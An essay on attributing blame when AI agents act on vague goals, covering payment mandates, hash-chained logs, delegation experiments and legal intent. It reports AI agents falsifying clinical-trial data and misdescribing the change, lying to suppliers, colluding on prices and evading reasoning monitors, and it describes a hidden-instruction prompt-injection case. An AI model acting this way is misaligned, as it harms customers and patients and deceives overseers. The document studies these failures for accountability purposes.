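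If the user is present, they approve the exact basket. If not, they approve limits in advance, such as a maximum price, in a mandate that names the agent's public key. The agent later signs the final basket, and the shop checks that it falls within the limits. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts show what the user approved and what each company saw.

But a mandate records what the user approved, which may differ from what they told the agent to do. The agent drafts the mandate after working out what the user wants, and AP2 doesn't specify how it should do that. A user who skims the screen and taps "approve" may sign something they never asked for. AP2 also lets a shop or payment company rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of the user's own credential, and then the evidence is only as reliable as that provider's login.

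Luitel (2026), in the Fortune article *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, describes a possible failure in which a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The retailer's records show an order through the user's account, the agent provider's records show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's records show the charge. All of these records may be accurate, yet nothing in them links the charge to that task. The agent may have used a standing permission that the user granted weeks earlier, and the retailer could not see that today's task was only to look.

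Luitel proposes giving each task a random reference number that is included in every request and appears in every company's records. The agent provider would keep the user's original words with the structured rule that the user approved, so that an investigator could compare them. The retailer would check the rule before taking the money. AP2 provides some of this, but does not specify who bears the loss, how long each company must keep the evidence or how anyone retrieves it.

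US policy has the same gap. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents authorised to act for a user to keep real-time records of what they do. It would not expressly require records that can be linked across companies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for the US government, is working on agent identity but plans to start with agents inside a single organisation.

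Signed authorisations are probably more useful for clearing honest people than for catching dishonest ones. The shirt buyer would be glad to produce a signed "no purchase" rule. A shop owner who orders fake reviews has no reason to sign anything, and posting a review involves no checkout where a signature would be requested. A review site could demand a mandate for each post, but the mandate would probably just read "post a review".

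### How a tamper-evident log works

Each entry in a tamper-evident log includes the hash of the entry before it, which chains the entries together. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from text. The same text always gives the same hash, even a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same hash.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft standard for agent logs, uses a common type of hash that is 64 characters long. The example below uses invented four-character hashes.

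| Entry | Contents | Hash of the entry before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 09:00, owner: "post 40 five-star reviews from invented buyers" | None |
| 2 | 09:02, agent: posts 40 reviews | 7c1e |
| 3 | 09:10, owner: "good, now do 40 more" | b94d |

Suppose the owner gets access to the log and changes entry 1 to "ask 40 recent buyers for reviews". The hash of entry 1 is now, say, 2f80, but entry 2 still contains 7c1e. Anyone who recalculates the hashes will see that they don't match. The owner could put 2f80 into entry 2, but this changes the hash of entry 2, which then no longer matches the one stored in entry 3.

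The owner could then fix entry 3 as well, making the whole chain consistent again. By Sharif's estimates, preparing and hashing an entry takes about a tenth of a millisecond, so a computer could redo a log of 10,000 entries in about a second. The chain alone therefore protects only against careless editing. Digital signatures stop people without the signing key from rewriting the log this way, but an owner who holds the key could still do it.

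It also doesn't protect the end of the log. If someone deletes entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still match, and the order for 40 more reviews is lost. Someone could also reword entry 3 undetected, since no later entry contains its hash.

Giving the latest hash to an outsider solves both problems. Suppose the hash of entry 3 is 51fa, and the software company sends this to an independent party at 09:11. Anyone who later deletes entry 3, or rewrites the chain from entry 1, ends up with a log whose last hash isn't 51fa. The outsider doesn't need to see the entries. Sharif recommends a closing record for each session, with the number of entries and a hash that covers all of them, and a copy of that hash in a separate system that only allows additions. Sending hashes more often leaves less time for tampering. If the company sends one only at midnight, someone can rewrite that morning's instructions at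 any point during the day without causing a mismatch.

Hashes cannot reveal an instruction that never entered the log. If the owner had phoned the software company and a member of staff had set up the job, the log might start with the agent posting 40 reviews, and every hash would match. Sharif acknowledges that an agent that writes its own log can also leave something out without anyone noticing. A rule that every action must refer to a recorded instruction would at least make it obvious that an entry was missing.

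Another drawback of Sharif's format for this purpose is that, to protect privacy, it bans the text of instructions from the log and records only a hash of what the agent received. An investigator who already has an exact copy of an instruction can use the hash to confirm that it is genuine, but can't recover the instruction from the hash. Nguyen and Husain's log does not yet cover prompts, and stores only hashes of the details of each action. Either design would need a separate store for the text of instructions, and if someone deletes that text, the tamper-evident log will prove only that an instruction once existed.

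### Hard cases

If three employees share the shop's login, the record shows only that one of them ordered the reviews. Work schedules, devices and the rest of the conversation may help identify which one, but separate logins would be much easier than working it out afterwards. With fake reviews, identifying the person may not matter much to a regulator, which could simply act against the business, but it matters a great deal to an employee who might be sacked.

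A stolen login is worse, because an intact log then shows an explicit order from an innocent person's real account. Nguyen and Husain note that their system has the same weakness, because an organisation can't rely on its signed log if someone has stolen the signing key. If a login may have been stolen, investigators have to look at where and how the person logged in, and at who gained from the act. A thief has little reason to improve a stranger's product ratings, so "someone stole my password" is a weak excuse in the shop owner's case. It would be more believable if the agent had sent the shop's money to an unknown account.

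Sometimes the order comes from a web page. Suppose a shop owner's agent is researching suppliers, reads a page containing hidden instructions to post insults about a competitor, and obeys. The protocol of Chocron and colleagues would lead to the owner's account. They say the account remains responsible for the session, while the outsider who planted the text is the immediate cause of the harm. The record could show that the owner didn't order the insults, but only if it marks which text came from the owner and which from the page. It should also include the page as the agent saw it, because the outsider can change the page afterwards and a guilty owner could falsely blame a page. Identity certificates don't help here, because the agent's identity is genuine. In Nguyen and Husain's tests, attacks of this kind failed about half the time, whether or not the defences were on.

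When agents hire other agents, an investigator usually has to start from the last one and work backwards. If the shop owner's agent hires a second company's agent, which hires a third company's agent to write and post the reviews, a planted code will turn up in the third company's session. Sharif's format would help, because an agent that hands over work must record which agent received it and a hash of the task description. But AP2 leaves handovers between agents for later, and Nguyen and Husain don't yet record who delegated to whom. Even with a common format, each company keeps its own logs and can lose them or refuse to share them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes more broadly that once agents work across organisations, the necessary controls are increasingly ones that no single organisation can apply alone. Luitel's task number would make the search easier if every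 company in the chain passed it on.

Technology helps least when an employee types an order that a manager gave aloud. Investigators can trace the fake reviews to the session, the session to the employee's own account, and the account to the employee, who did type the order. The record is accurate, but people relying on it would blame the wrong person, or at least only one of two guilty people. An employee could get some protection by typing "Maria asked me this morning to get 40 reviews from invented buyers". A tamper-evident log can show that the employee wrote this at the time and didn't add it once the trouble started, but it can't show that Maria said it.

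## Whether vague goals escape attribution

If an investigator has every instruction the shop owner typed, and the only one about ratings is "get our rating to 4.8 by Friday", the investigator knows who gave the order but can't show that it was an order to cheat. How much this matters depends on how often people who want cheating choose vague wording, and on whether anyone has to prove what they wanted.

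### What people ask for when they can leave it vague

Köbis and colleagues measured the effect of vagueness with the die-roll task. In Study 1, they randomly assigned 597 people either to report ten rolls themselves or to have a simple program report for them, which they instructed in one of three ways. In Study 2, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, so the figures for the program cover only the roughly half who did.

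| Who reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The participant | Entered each roll | About 95% |
| A program with explicit rules | Stated what to report for each number from 1 to 6 | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Chose one of three sets of sample reports: honest, somewhat inflated or all sixes | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a seven-point dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

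The two studies gave almost the same results, so the pattern doesn't come from dishonest people choosing to delegate. Even when giving explicit rules, a quarter of participants spelled out their own cheating. A record of those rules would be close to a confession, while a record of the dial would contain only a number from 1 to 7.

The 15 per cent figure probably overstates how many people wanted to cheat, because the researchers counted participants as honest only if they turned the dial all the way to accuracy. Every other setting made the program inflate the reports, but participants didn't know by how much, and someone who picked the middle may have seen it as a sensible compromise. Those settings were therefore chosen both by people who wanted cheating without having to ask for it and by people who hadn't thought much about what they were asking for, and the two groups' records would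 look identical.

People who typed instructions in their own words behaved much more like those who wrote explicit rules. In Study 3, 390 people each wrote one instruction for a human agent and one for a machine, and they classed 25 per cent of these instructions as asking for at least some cheating. In the tax task, where 695 people did the same, the figure was about 22 per cent. These writers wanted machines to declare slightly less of their income than human agents (82.9 against 85.0 per cent), but the die-roll task showed no clear difference between instructions for machines and for humans.

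So people seem to be much less dishonest when they instruct an agent through a text box than through a dial. But a marketing agent could easily come with a dial, perhaps labelled from "steady growth" to "fast growth". The company that designed the agent would then have decided how little its customers' orders reveal.

Principals can also avoid giving a dishonest instruction by choosing an agent they expect to be dishonest. In a supplementary study, participants chose an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. The shop owner could do the same by hiring whichever marketing agent raised its last three customers' ratings to 4.9 in a week. The owner's instructions might then be innocent, and the evidence would be in what the owner read before hiring the agent.

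The models mostly complied when asked for full cheating, but responded less predictably to requests for partial cheating. In the tax task, they responded to such requests by declaring no income at all 8 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for human agents. Someone who asks an agent for partial cheating may therefore get a much bigger lie than they wanted. The tests of newer models described below use different tasks.

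### How outsiders read a hint

An investigator has to judge an instruction without knowing what its writer intended. Köbis and colleagues tested how well this works by asking 98 other people to read the die-roll instructions. These readers judged 40 per cent of the instructions dishonest, while the writers admitted to dishonesty in 25 per cent.

The two groups nearly agreed about full cheating, which readers saw in 15 to 19 per cent of instructions and writers in 13 to 15 per cent. Most of the gap came from partial cheating, which readers saw in just under a quarter of instructions and writers in only about a tenth.

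If the same rates held for 1,000 principals whose instructions were on file, readers would flag 400 of them and only 250 would admit to anything. At least 150 people would face an accusation that they denied. Some would be lying, since people tend to play down their own dishonesty, but others may have meant nothing by it, and an investigator couldn't tell from the text which were which. GPT-4 also classified the instructions and flagged 26 per cent, close to the writers' own figure. An investigator who used human readers would therefore have about one and a half times as many suspects as one who used GPT-4.

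The gap might be smaller in a real case. Most of the die-roll instructions had only one reader, who saw none of the surrounding conversation that an investigator would normally have. The writers had also just watched videos with sample instructions, some of which hinted at cheating, and this may have encouraged them to hint. Still, the result suggests that explicit orders are reliable evidence and hints are not. A hint might justify looking at the rest of someone's records, but it would be a poor basis for a fine.

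### Showing people what they are asking for

If people cheat through a dial because they don't understand what it does, showing them its effects should reduce cheating. *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* (Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 788 people and the same seven-point dial. Half of the participants could preview what the program would report at each setting. Separately, half saw the ends of the dial labelled "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating" instead of "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

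| Version of the dial | Mean setting (1 = no cheating, 7 = maximum) |
| --- | --- |
| No preview | 4.09 |
| Preview | 4.28 |
| "Profit" label | 4.80 |
| "Cheating" label | 3.56 |

The preview made no significant difference, although people used it. They tried about 7.5 settings on average, compared with 2.8 without a preview, and predicted the program's reports more accurately. People therefore still cheated when they understood what the dial did.

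The new label reduced cheating. With the "profit" label, the most common choice was the maximum, which 31 per cent of people picked. With the "cheating" label, it was complete honesty, at 30 per cent, but 20 per cent still chose the maximum. The bonuses were only £0.35 to £0.60, and participants may have taken the word "cheating" as a sign that the researchers disapproved, so the effect could be weaker when more money is at stake.

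The preview is more useful for attribution than these results suggest. Someone who chooses setting 7 after watching it turn every roll into a six can't credibly claim ignorance. A preview can therefore help prove what a principal knew, even if it deters nobody. Asking people afterwards what they expected works less well. The higher the setting participants had chosen, the more they underestimated how much it would inflate their pay, and Engelmann and colleagues suggest that some may have been protecting their plausible deniability.

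### Five versions of the same order

Criminal law distinguishes several states of mind, and a vague order may prove one but not another. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for many US state laws, a person acts with intent if they want the result, with knowledge if they are practically certain it will happen, and recklessly if they consciously ignore a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

Wilful blindness is a legal substitute for knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that it requires a person to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning the truth. Other countries define it somewhat differently.

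The table shows roughly what each of five versions of the shop owner's order would prove if the agent went on to post fake reviews and an investigator had no other evidence.

| What the owner typed | Intent | Knowledge | Recklessness | Wilful blindness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Post 40 five-star reviews from invented buyers" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No need to prove it |
| "Get 40 five-star reviews up by Friday. I don't care if the buyers are real" | No, since real buyers would do | Probably not | Yes | No, the owner isn't avoiding anything |
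| "Get us to 4.8 by Friday, and don't tell me how" | No | Only through wilful blindness | Arguably | Half of it: the avoidance but not the suspicion |
| "Get us to 4.8 by Friday, whatever it takes" | No | No | Weak evidence | No |
| "Get our rating to 4.8 by Friday" | No | No | No | No |

"Don't tell me how" is weaker evidence than it sounds, because busy people say it about all sorts of jobs. To prove wilful blindness, an investigator would also need evidence that the owner suspected fraud, such as a message from the previous week asking whether review sites can detect invented customers. "Whatever it takes" is weaker still, because people say it about honest work.

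Even the target alone may look worse once an investigator works out whether it could be met honestly. Suppose the shop has 20 reviews with an average of 4.4. To reach 4.8, it needs 40 more reviews, all with five stars, because (20 × 4.4 + 40 × 5) ÷ 60 = 4.8. If the shop normally gets two reviews a week, it has almost no honest way to get 40 by Friday. An owner who knew that and set the target anyway was at least taking the risk that the agent would cheat.

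However, most people don't do this calculation before they set a target. Managers often set impossible targets, and usually the result is just a missed deadline. The calculation is a good reason to ask the owner questions, but it proves little until the owner has seen it.

### Whether record-keeping makes people hint

*The logic of indirect speech* (Pinker, Nowak and Lee, 2008) explains why people hint. In its main example, a police officer stops a driver for speeding. The driver would rather pay a bribe than a fine, but doesn't know whether the officer is corrupt. Suppose the fine is $200, the bribe is $50, an arrest for bribery costs the driver $5,000, and half of all officers are corrupt (the numbers are invented).

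- If the driver says nothing, they pay the $200 fine.
- If they openly offer $50, they pay $50 to a corrupt officer but suffer an arrest by an honest one, for an average cost of $2,525.
- If they say "maybe we could sort this out here", a corrupt officer takes the $50. An honest one may suspect a bribe but can't prove it, so they just write the ticket. The average cost is $125.

The hint is best because a corrupt officer will act on it, but an honest officer can't make an arrest based on it. It would lose this advantage if corrupt officers didn't understand it, or if it were enough to justify an arrest.

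The shop owner has no reason to hint to an AI agent that carries out explicit orders and never reports anyone, because it is like an officer known to be corrupt. But if the instructions are recorded, an investigator may read them later, and the investigator is like the honest officer. The model predicts that owners who expect this will speak less plainly, as long as the agent still understands them, so keeping records would weaken the evidence they contain. Better refusals could have the same effect, since a principal whose agent refuses a plain order might next give it only a target.

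Published transcripts from central banks provide a partial test. The US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee taped its meetings, and most members assumed that staff later erased the tapes. In 1993 they learned that the Fed had kept transcripts, and it then began publishing them with a five-year delay. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members voiced less disagreement afterwards. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) found that, compared with more experienced members, newer members came with more prepared material after the change but took less part in the back-and-forth over policy.

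The two papers are decent evidence that people speak more cautiously when strangers may read the record years later. They are only weak evidence that people who want something dishonest will switch to hints, because neither paper measured hinting and disagreeing about interest rates isn't wrongdoing.

Many people also write down incriminating things when they should know better. Krafton's executives discussed their takeover of the studio on Slack, even though companies routinely have to hand over such messages in lawsuits. Most likely, careless principals will keep typing explicit orders, while calculating ones will learn to hint or avoid recorded systems. Records would then help identify many offenders, but fewer of the worst ones.

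### Agents that cheat to meet a target

An agent may cheat even when its principal didn't hint that it should. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 simulated work tasks in which a performance target conflicts with rules the agent must follow. One version of each task tells the agent to ensure the result ("we must ensure that the analysis shows statistical significance"), and the other only mentions that a good result would be valuable.

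In one task, an agent recruits patients for a clinical trial. Its standing instructions are to recruit only people who qualify, and its instructions for the day are to invite at least 50 eligible patients. The database contains 30 patients who qualify and 25 whose lab results are just over the limit. An agent running on the model Minimax-M2.7 decided, without evidence, that the 25 results "might be data entry errors" and overwrote them with lower numbers.

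The researchers tested 12 models, most of them from the first half of 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 didn't break the rules in any of its 80 runs. GPT-5.5 broke them in 21 per cent of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 44 per cent and Grok 4.20 in 63 per cent. Most of the models broke them in at least 25 per cent of runs.

The wording of the principal's prompt made little difference to how often models cheated, and much less than the choice of model did. In 473 cases, a model completed both a version of a task that demanded the result and a version that only mentioned the goal. Models cheated in about 34 per cent of these cases under the demand and in about 29 per cent under the softer version. In 30 cases, a model behaved well under the demand but cheated under the softer version.

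These figures don't measure how often agents cheat in real workplaces, because the researchers designed the tasks to tempt them. The researchers also relied on AI judges to identify violations, with no human check. Newer models don't always behave better. When the researchers compared nine models with their predecessors, the violation rate fell in five families and rose in four. OpenAI's rose from 6 per cent with GPT-5.1 to 21 per cent with GPT-5.5.

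#### Simulated businesses

Agents that run simulated businesses show similar behaviour. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, told Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise the bank balance of a simulated vending-machine business. The company reported in February 2026 that the agent promised a customer a refund and then chose not to pay it, and lied to suppliers to get better prices. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), which reviews research on AI agents in markets, describes this as part of a recurring pattern in which agents behave worse once honesty costs them money.

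Researchers can use pricing experiments to compare a bare target with an explicit order. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a small DeepSeek model set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each unit cost $1 to make, and the price would be about $1.47 under full competition and about $1.93 under a perfect cartel. The researchers measured collusion by how far the firms' profit had moved from the competitive level (0 per cent) towards the cartel level (100 per cent).

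| Instruction | Average price | Profit gain from collusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximise profit | $1.67 | 44% |
| Maximise profit, with an explicit order to collude | $1.78 | 61% |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | $1.90 | 19% |

Firms that said nothing about collusion got roughly 70 per cent of the benefit of ordering it. Telling the agents not to collude made things worse for customers, who paid almost the cartel price. The firms also earned less, because the small model priced badly. GPT-5.4 responded better to the same kind of warning.

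Small changes in innocent wording can also matter. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with two prompts, neither of which told the agents to collude. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the prompt that stressed long-run profit raised them much further than the one that mentioned that lower prices can increase sales. An investigator would be unlikely to suspect a firm because it used the long-run profit prompt.

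The principal may not have written the prompt. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), software repeatedly rewrote the agents' instructions to increase profit, and the agents came to keep their prices high more steadily. A record of those instructions should show that software wrote them.

Fake reviews differ from high prices, though, because a review from an invented buyer is deceptive no matter who thought of it. Competing firms can usually match each other's prices lawfully if they haven't agreed to, so the firms in these experiments might not have broken the law.

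### Whether the record clears the principal

Two shop owners could both tell an agent to "get our rating to 4.8 by Friday", one expecting it to e-mail old customers for reviews and the other counting on it to make up reviews from fake customers. If the agent posts fake reviews for both, anyone judging by the recorded instructions will clear both owners, even though the second intended the fraud.

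The fake reviews don't show which owners wanted fraud. Suppose that 1,000 owners give the agent only a target, that 100 of them secretly hope for fraud, and that the agent fakes reviews in 30 per cent of jobs, whatever the owner wants. Of the 300 owners whose agents cheat, only 30 wanted fraud. That is 10 per cent, the same share as among all 1,000 owners.

The conclusion changes if the model almost never cheats to meet a bare target, because fake reviews from such a model would suggest that somebody gave a further order missing from the record. It also changes if the dishonest owners deliberately chose an agent with a reputation for cheating. Investigators should therefore find out which model an agent was running on and how that model behaves under pressure. Test results like those of Li and colleagues could be useful evidence.

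An order to obey the rules isn't much help either. The recruitment agent was given one and falsified the records anyway. A dishonest owner could easily add "follow all applicable laws" to every instruction, and if enough owners did, the phrase would soon become meaningless.

#### Responsibility without intent

Investigators often don't need to prove intent. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, can generally act against a deceptive practice without showing that the company meant to deceive anyone. Civil penalties for breaking the FTC's rules generally require knowledge, but the circumstances can imply it.

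FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has said that companies can't blame their AI agents. *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that he argued at an event on 25 September 2026 that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (PYMNTS, 2026) states that giving software the power to act doesn't make the software responsible.

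Ferguson's comparison works best for explicit orders. An owner who asks an agent for a higher rating and gets reviews from 40 invented customers didn't tell the agent to invent them. But the owner chose the agent, set the target and profited from the result, so it seems fair to make the business remove the reviews and compensate anyone they misled. Otherwise, businesses could benefit from fraud by not asking how their agents get results.

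Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". The columnist Zweifel-Keegan concludes from this that companies will need logs showing who authorised each task and within what limits, but the FTC has not announced any such requirement.

Ferguson has been much more lenient towards companies that make AI tools. In 2024, as a commissioner, he opposed the FTC's action against Rytr, the review-writing tool that turned vague guidance into specific false claims. He argued that the agency shouldn't punish a developer just because customers could misuse its general-purpose tool. The FTC withdrew its order against Rytr in 2025, under his leadership. If the toolmaker isn't responsible for the false details and the customer never asked for them, either nobody is liable or the customer is liable without having intended the fraud.

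Criminal cases are harder. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains that US prosecutors in a hacking case must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. That is a serious obstacle in cases like the July break-in at Hugging Face, because no human at OpenAI told the agents to attack anyone. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that the first company whose agents did this could say it hadn't known they were capable of it, but that companies can no longer say so after several such incidents.

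The same reasoning applies to the shop owner. Fake reviews that follow a single instruction giving only a target could easily be an accident. But if the owner has seen fake reviews appear twice and then types the same target a third time, that explanation is much less believable, even though the instruction is just as vague. A series of instructions can therefore prove more than any single one.

### Records that make a vague order clearer

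The agent could restate a vague order before acting on it. In the shop example, it might reply that the target requires 40 new five-star reviews and that the shop usually gets two a week. It might add that it plans to e-mail 200 past customers and will not write any reviews itself. If the owner answers "fine", the record is good evidence of innocence. If the owner answers "that won't be enough, find another way", the record is much more suspicious. The owner has also seen the arithmetic, so they can't later claim to have thought the target was realistic.

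A clarifying question makes hinting harder. If the agent asks "may I write reviews on behalf of people who haven't bought anything?", the owner has to say yes, say no or avoid the question. Answering such a direct question with "use your judgement" would be reasonable evidence of recklessness, though it isn't an order to commit fraud.

Engelmann and colleagues' results suggest that the wording of these messages matters. A restatement such as "invent 40 customers" might put some people off, while "strengthen social proof" probably wouldn't. Their preview results also suggest that an accurate but neutral description would deter few people, although it would still show what the owner knew.

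Keeping the plan the agent displayed and the owner's approval is useful for similar reasons. If the plan included fake reviews and the owner approved it, the owner probably knew about them, even though the agent thought of the idea. If the plan was honest and the agent then did something else, the owner has a good defence. Investigators need both the plan and the action log to tell these cases apart.

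Requiring all this for every task would train people to confirm everything without reading it. It would be better for agents to ask only when a target looks unreachable by honest means, or when the plan involves pretending to be someone else. Even then, an agent that breaks rules to meet a target may also describe its plan misleadingly. The recruitment agent called its falsified lab results "data quality corrections", and a busy manager could easily approve a plan described that way.

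The principal's reaction to the results may be the best evidence of what they intended. An owner who finds 40 fake reviews and orders their removal was probably surprised by them, while one who replies "good, now do 40 more" was clearly satisfied. Praise doesn't prove that the owner wanted the first 40, but it is strong evidence that they wanted the next 40. Collecting this evidence takes no extra confirmations or new technology, but the record must continue after the task is finished and include what the agent reported back and whether the owner opened the report. If the report says only "rating now 4.8", the owner may still not know how the agent raised it.

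AI models could help make those reports more honest. Li and colleagues asked the models to judge their own runs afterwards, and the models identified about 83 per cent of their violations as unethical. A deployer could have a model check each finished job and send the principal a plain warning, such as "these reviews come from people who don't exist". The principal could no longer claim ignorance after reading it. The check would miss some cases and might work less well outside a test, but it would cost little and wouldn't interrupt anyone's work.

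#### The limits of reasoning traces

An agent's written reasoning sometimes contains the missing evidence. The recruitment agent, for example, wrote out its excuse for changing the lab results. But a reasoning trace with nothing suspicious in it isn't good evidence that the agent behaved well.

Riemer and colleagues altered the pricing model's internal calculations while it reasoned. Depending on the direction of the change, the agents either competed almost perfectly, with a profit gain of 1 per cent, or colluded heavily, with a gain of 78 per cent. But a second model, which read the reasoning, estimated the likelihood of collusion at between 32 and 34 per cent throughout. A panel of seven models also failed to detect the shift. The experiment used a small model that the researchers had altered, so traces from ordinary agents may be more informative, but any trace contains only the model's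 guess at what the owner wanted.

Riemer and colleagues propose that regulators stop looking for intent in these cases and assume that pricing agents collude. A firm that wanted to use one would have to show through tests that the agent competes properly. This avoids the problem of vague instructions, but testing would be expensive for a small shop, so the company that sells the agent would have to do it. The proposal also wouldn't identify the people who wanted the agent to cheat. For fake reviews, making the business responsible for whatever its agent posts would achieve much the same thing more cheaply. Instruction records would then matter mainly for deciding whether to punish a particular person, such as an employee who says they only passed on the target.

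## Whether the expectation of being traced deters cheating

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies whether people know that their instructions to an AI will be kept and traced to them. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give everyone a task in which they can gain by cheating, tell half of them that each instruction will be recorded under their name, and compare what the two groups ask for. Köbis and colleagues measured how cheating varies with the type of instruction, but they kept every participant's instructions, so their results can't show how keeping them affects cheating.

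### Observers who flag instructions

The closest study is about people who blow the whistle on dishonest instructions. In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation* (Purcell, Köbis and colleagues, 2026), 600 principals told either a human agent or an AI agent how strongly to put profit ahead of accuracy when reporting die rolls. Dishonest reports could cost a charity money. Three language models served as the AI agents, and the charity lost more when principals delegated to AI than to people.

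The researchers then let 300 observers flag a principal's instruction. Flagging cost the observer money, but it sent the principal's gain to the charity instead. Observers flagged more often when the request was more dishonest, and it made no difference to them whether the request had gone to a human or a machine. Because principals had asked the AI agents for more dishonesty, observers flagged more of those instructions, which fully offset the extra harm from using AI.

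This is good news about observers, but it probably isn't evidence of deterrence. The abstract presents the principals' choices and the observers' flags as separate studies, and mentions no warning to principals that anyone might flag them. An observer can't deter a principal who doesn't expect one. The experiment demonstrates correction, in which somebody undoes the harm after the principal has given the order.

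Correction also requires someone to read every instruction, as observers did in the experiment. If they had read only one instruction in 50, they would have cancelled about 2 per cent as much. Deterrence is attractive because it might also reduce cheating in the other 49, which nobody would read.

### Lying when the truth is on file

Economists have tested something closer to deterrence with variants of the die-roll task. Usually only the participant sees the true number, but in the observed version a computer draws it, so the experimenter can later compare it with what the participant reported.

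Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018), in *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie*, built a model of how this changes behaviour. In simplified form, someone who draws the number i and reports the number j gets

U(i, j) = v(j) − c(i, j) + γs

Here v(j) is the money paid for reporting j, c(i, j) is the discomfort of lying (zero for an honest report), s is how honest the person looks on a scale from 0 to 1, and γ is how much they care about looking honest. If the experimenter can see the draw, s is 1 for the truth and 0 for any lie, however small. If not, s is the share of people reporting j who are telling the truth, because an outsider sees only the report. The highest numbers look the most suspicious because liars tend to choose them.

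In an invented example, people draw a number from 1 to 10 and receive the number they report in euros. Anna and Ben both draw a 4. For each of them, the discomfort of telling any lie is as bad as losing €1. Looking completely honest is worth €4 to Anna and €6 to Ben. Of the people who report a 9, 70 per cent are honest, compared with 40 per cent of those who report a 10.

| Report | Anna, draw hidden | Anna, draw visible | Ben, draw hidden | Ben, draw visible |
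| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 (the truth) | 8.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 9 | 10.8 | 8.0 | 12.2 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 10.6 | 9.0 | 11.4 | 9.0 |

With the draw hidden, Anna and Ben both do best by reporting 9. They give up €1 to look less like liars. Once the experimenter can see the draw, reporting 9 looks as bad as reporting 10, so there is no reason to give up the €1. Ben switches to the truth, and Anna reports 10.

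Gneezy and colleagues found much the same pattern in their experiment. Partial lies became much rarer when the experimenter could see the draw, but full lies persisted. Abeler and colleagues independently ran a similar test and got similar results. If principals behave like this, keeping a record of their instructions would deter people who want slightly inflated claims, but some of those who want the most inflated claims would carry on.

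#### Telling people that the record exists

Neither experiment told participants outright that the experimenter could check the draw. Crede and von Bieberstein, in *Reputation and lying aversion in the die roll paradigm*, suspected that some participants hadn't realised the draw could be checked, or had preferred not to think about it. They ran the test again with 140 people at the University of Paderborn. One group rolled a real die in private. The other rolled a digital die and was told in its instructions that the computer would save the result but the experimenter wouldn't check it when paying them.

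| Payoff reported | Private die (56 people) | Saved digital die (84 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €0 | 16.1% | 16.7% |
| €1 | 5.4% | 20.2% |
| €2 | 7.1% | 15.5% |
| €3 | 10.7% | 19.0% |
| €4 | 25.0% | 14.3% |
| €5 | 35.7% | 14.3% |

If everyone reported honestly, each row would hold about 16.7 per cent of the reports. The digital group's reports were close to that, but the private group's were far from it. The saved rolls show that 78 of the 84 people in the digital group reported truthfully. Three reported more than they had rolled, and one of them claimed the full €5. Another three reported less, two of them apparently because they had entered their second roll by mistake.

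This is the closest laboratory equivalent to an instruction record. Nobody was watching the participants, and they had no reason to expect a fine, yet almost all of them were honest once they knew there would be proof.

However, the experiment changed both the die and the sentence about saving, so attributing the result to the sentence requires comparing Paderborn with the earlier experiments, where the draw was also digital and some people still lied fully. Those experiments used different participants and somewhat different procedures. The stakes were also only €5, and the experimenter was about to pay the participants in person. A shop owner may gain much more and will never meet the people who run the software.

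### Which kind of watching matters

Being "observed" can mean that someone can prove the lie, that someone knows who made the report, or that someone is watching but cannot prove anything. An instruction record could involve any of these, so it matters which one changes behaviour.

Fries, Gneezy and colleagues (2021), in *Observability and lying*, separately varied how much of the true draw the experimenter could see and how anonymous the reports were. People cheated less when the experimenter could see more of the draw, but making the reports more anonymous had no effect on the average report. The second result seems to count against a proposal that relies on identifying people, although participants had little to fear from the experimenter knowing who they were, while a shop owner could face a fine or lose their account with the review site.

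*The Influence of Self and Social Image Concerns on Lying* (Bašić and Quercia, 2020) found that being watched can reduce lying even when the observer can't tell whether someone has lied. In the first experiment, at the University of Bonn, some participants rolled a die in private and reported the result while another participant watched their face and their screen on live video. The observer could see the report but not the roll. These participants reported an average of 4.34, compared with 4.70 among people who saw a clip of a newsreader instead. Honest reports would average 3.5, so being observed reduced the exaggeration by about 30 per cent. People who watched live video of their own face reported an average of 4.62, which wasn't significantly different from the newsreader group.

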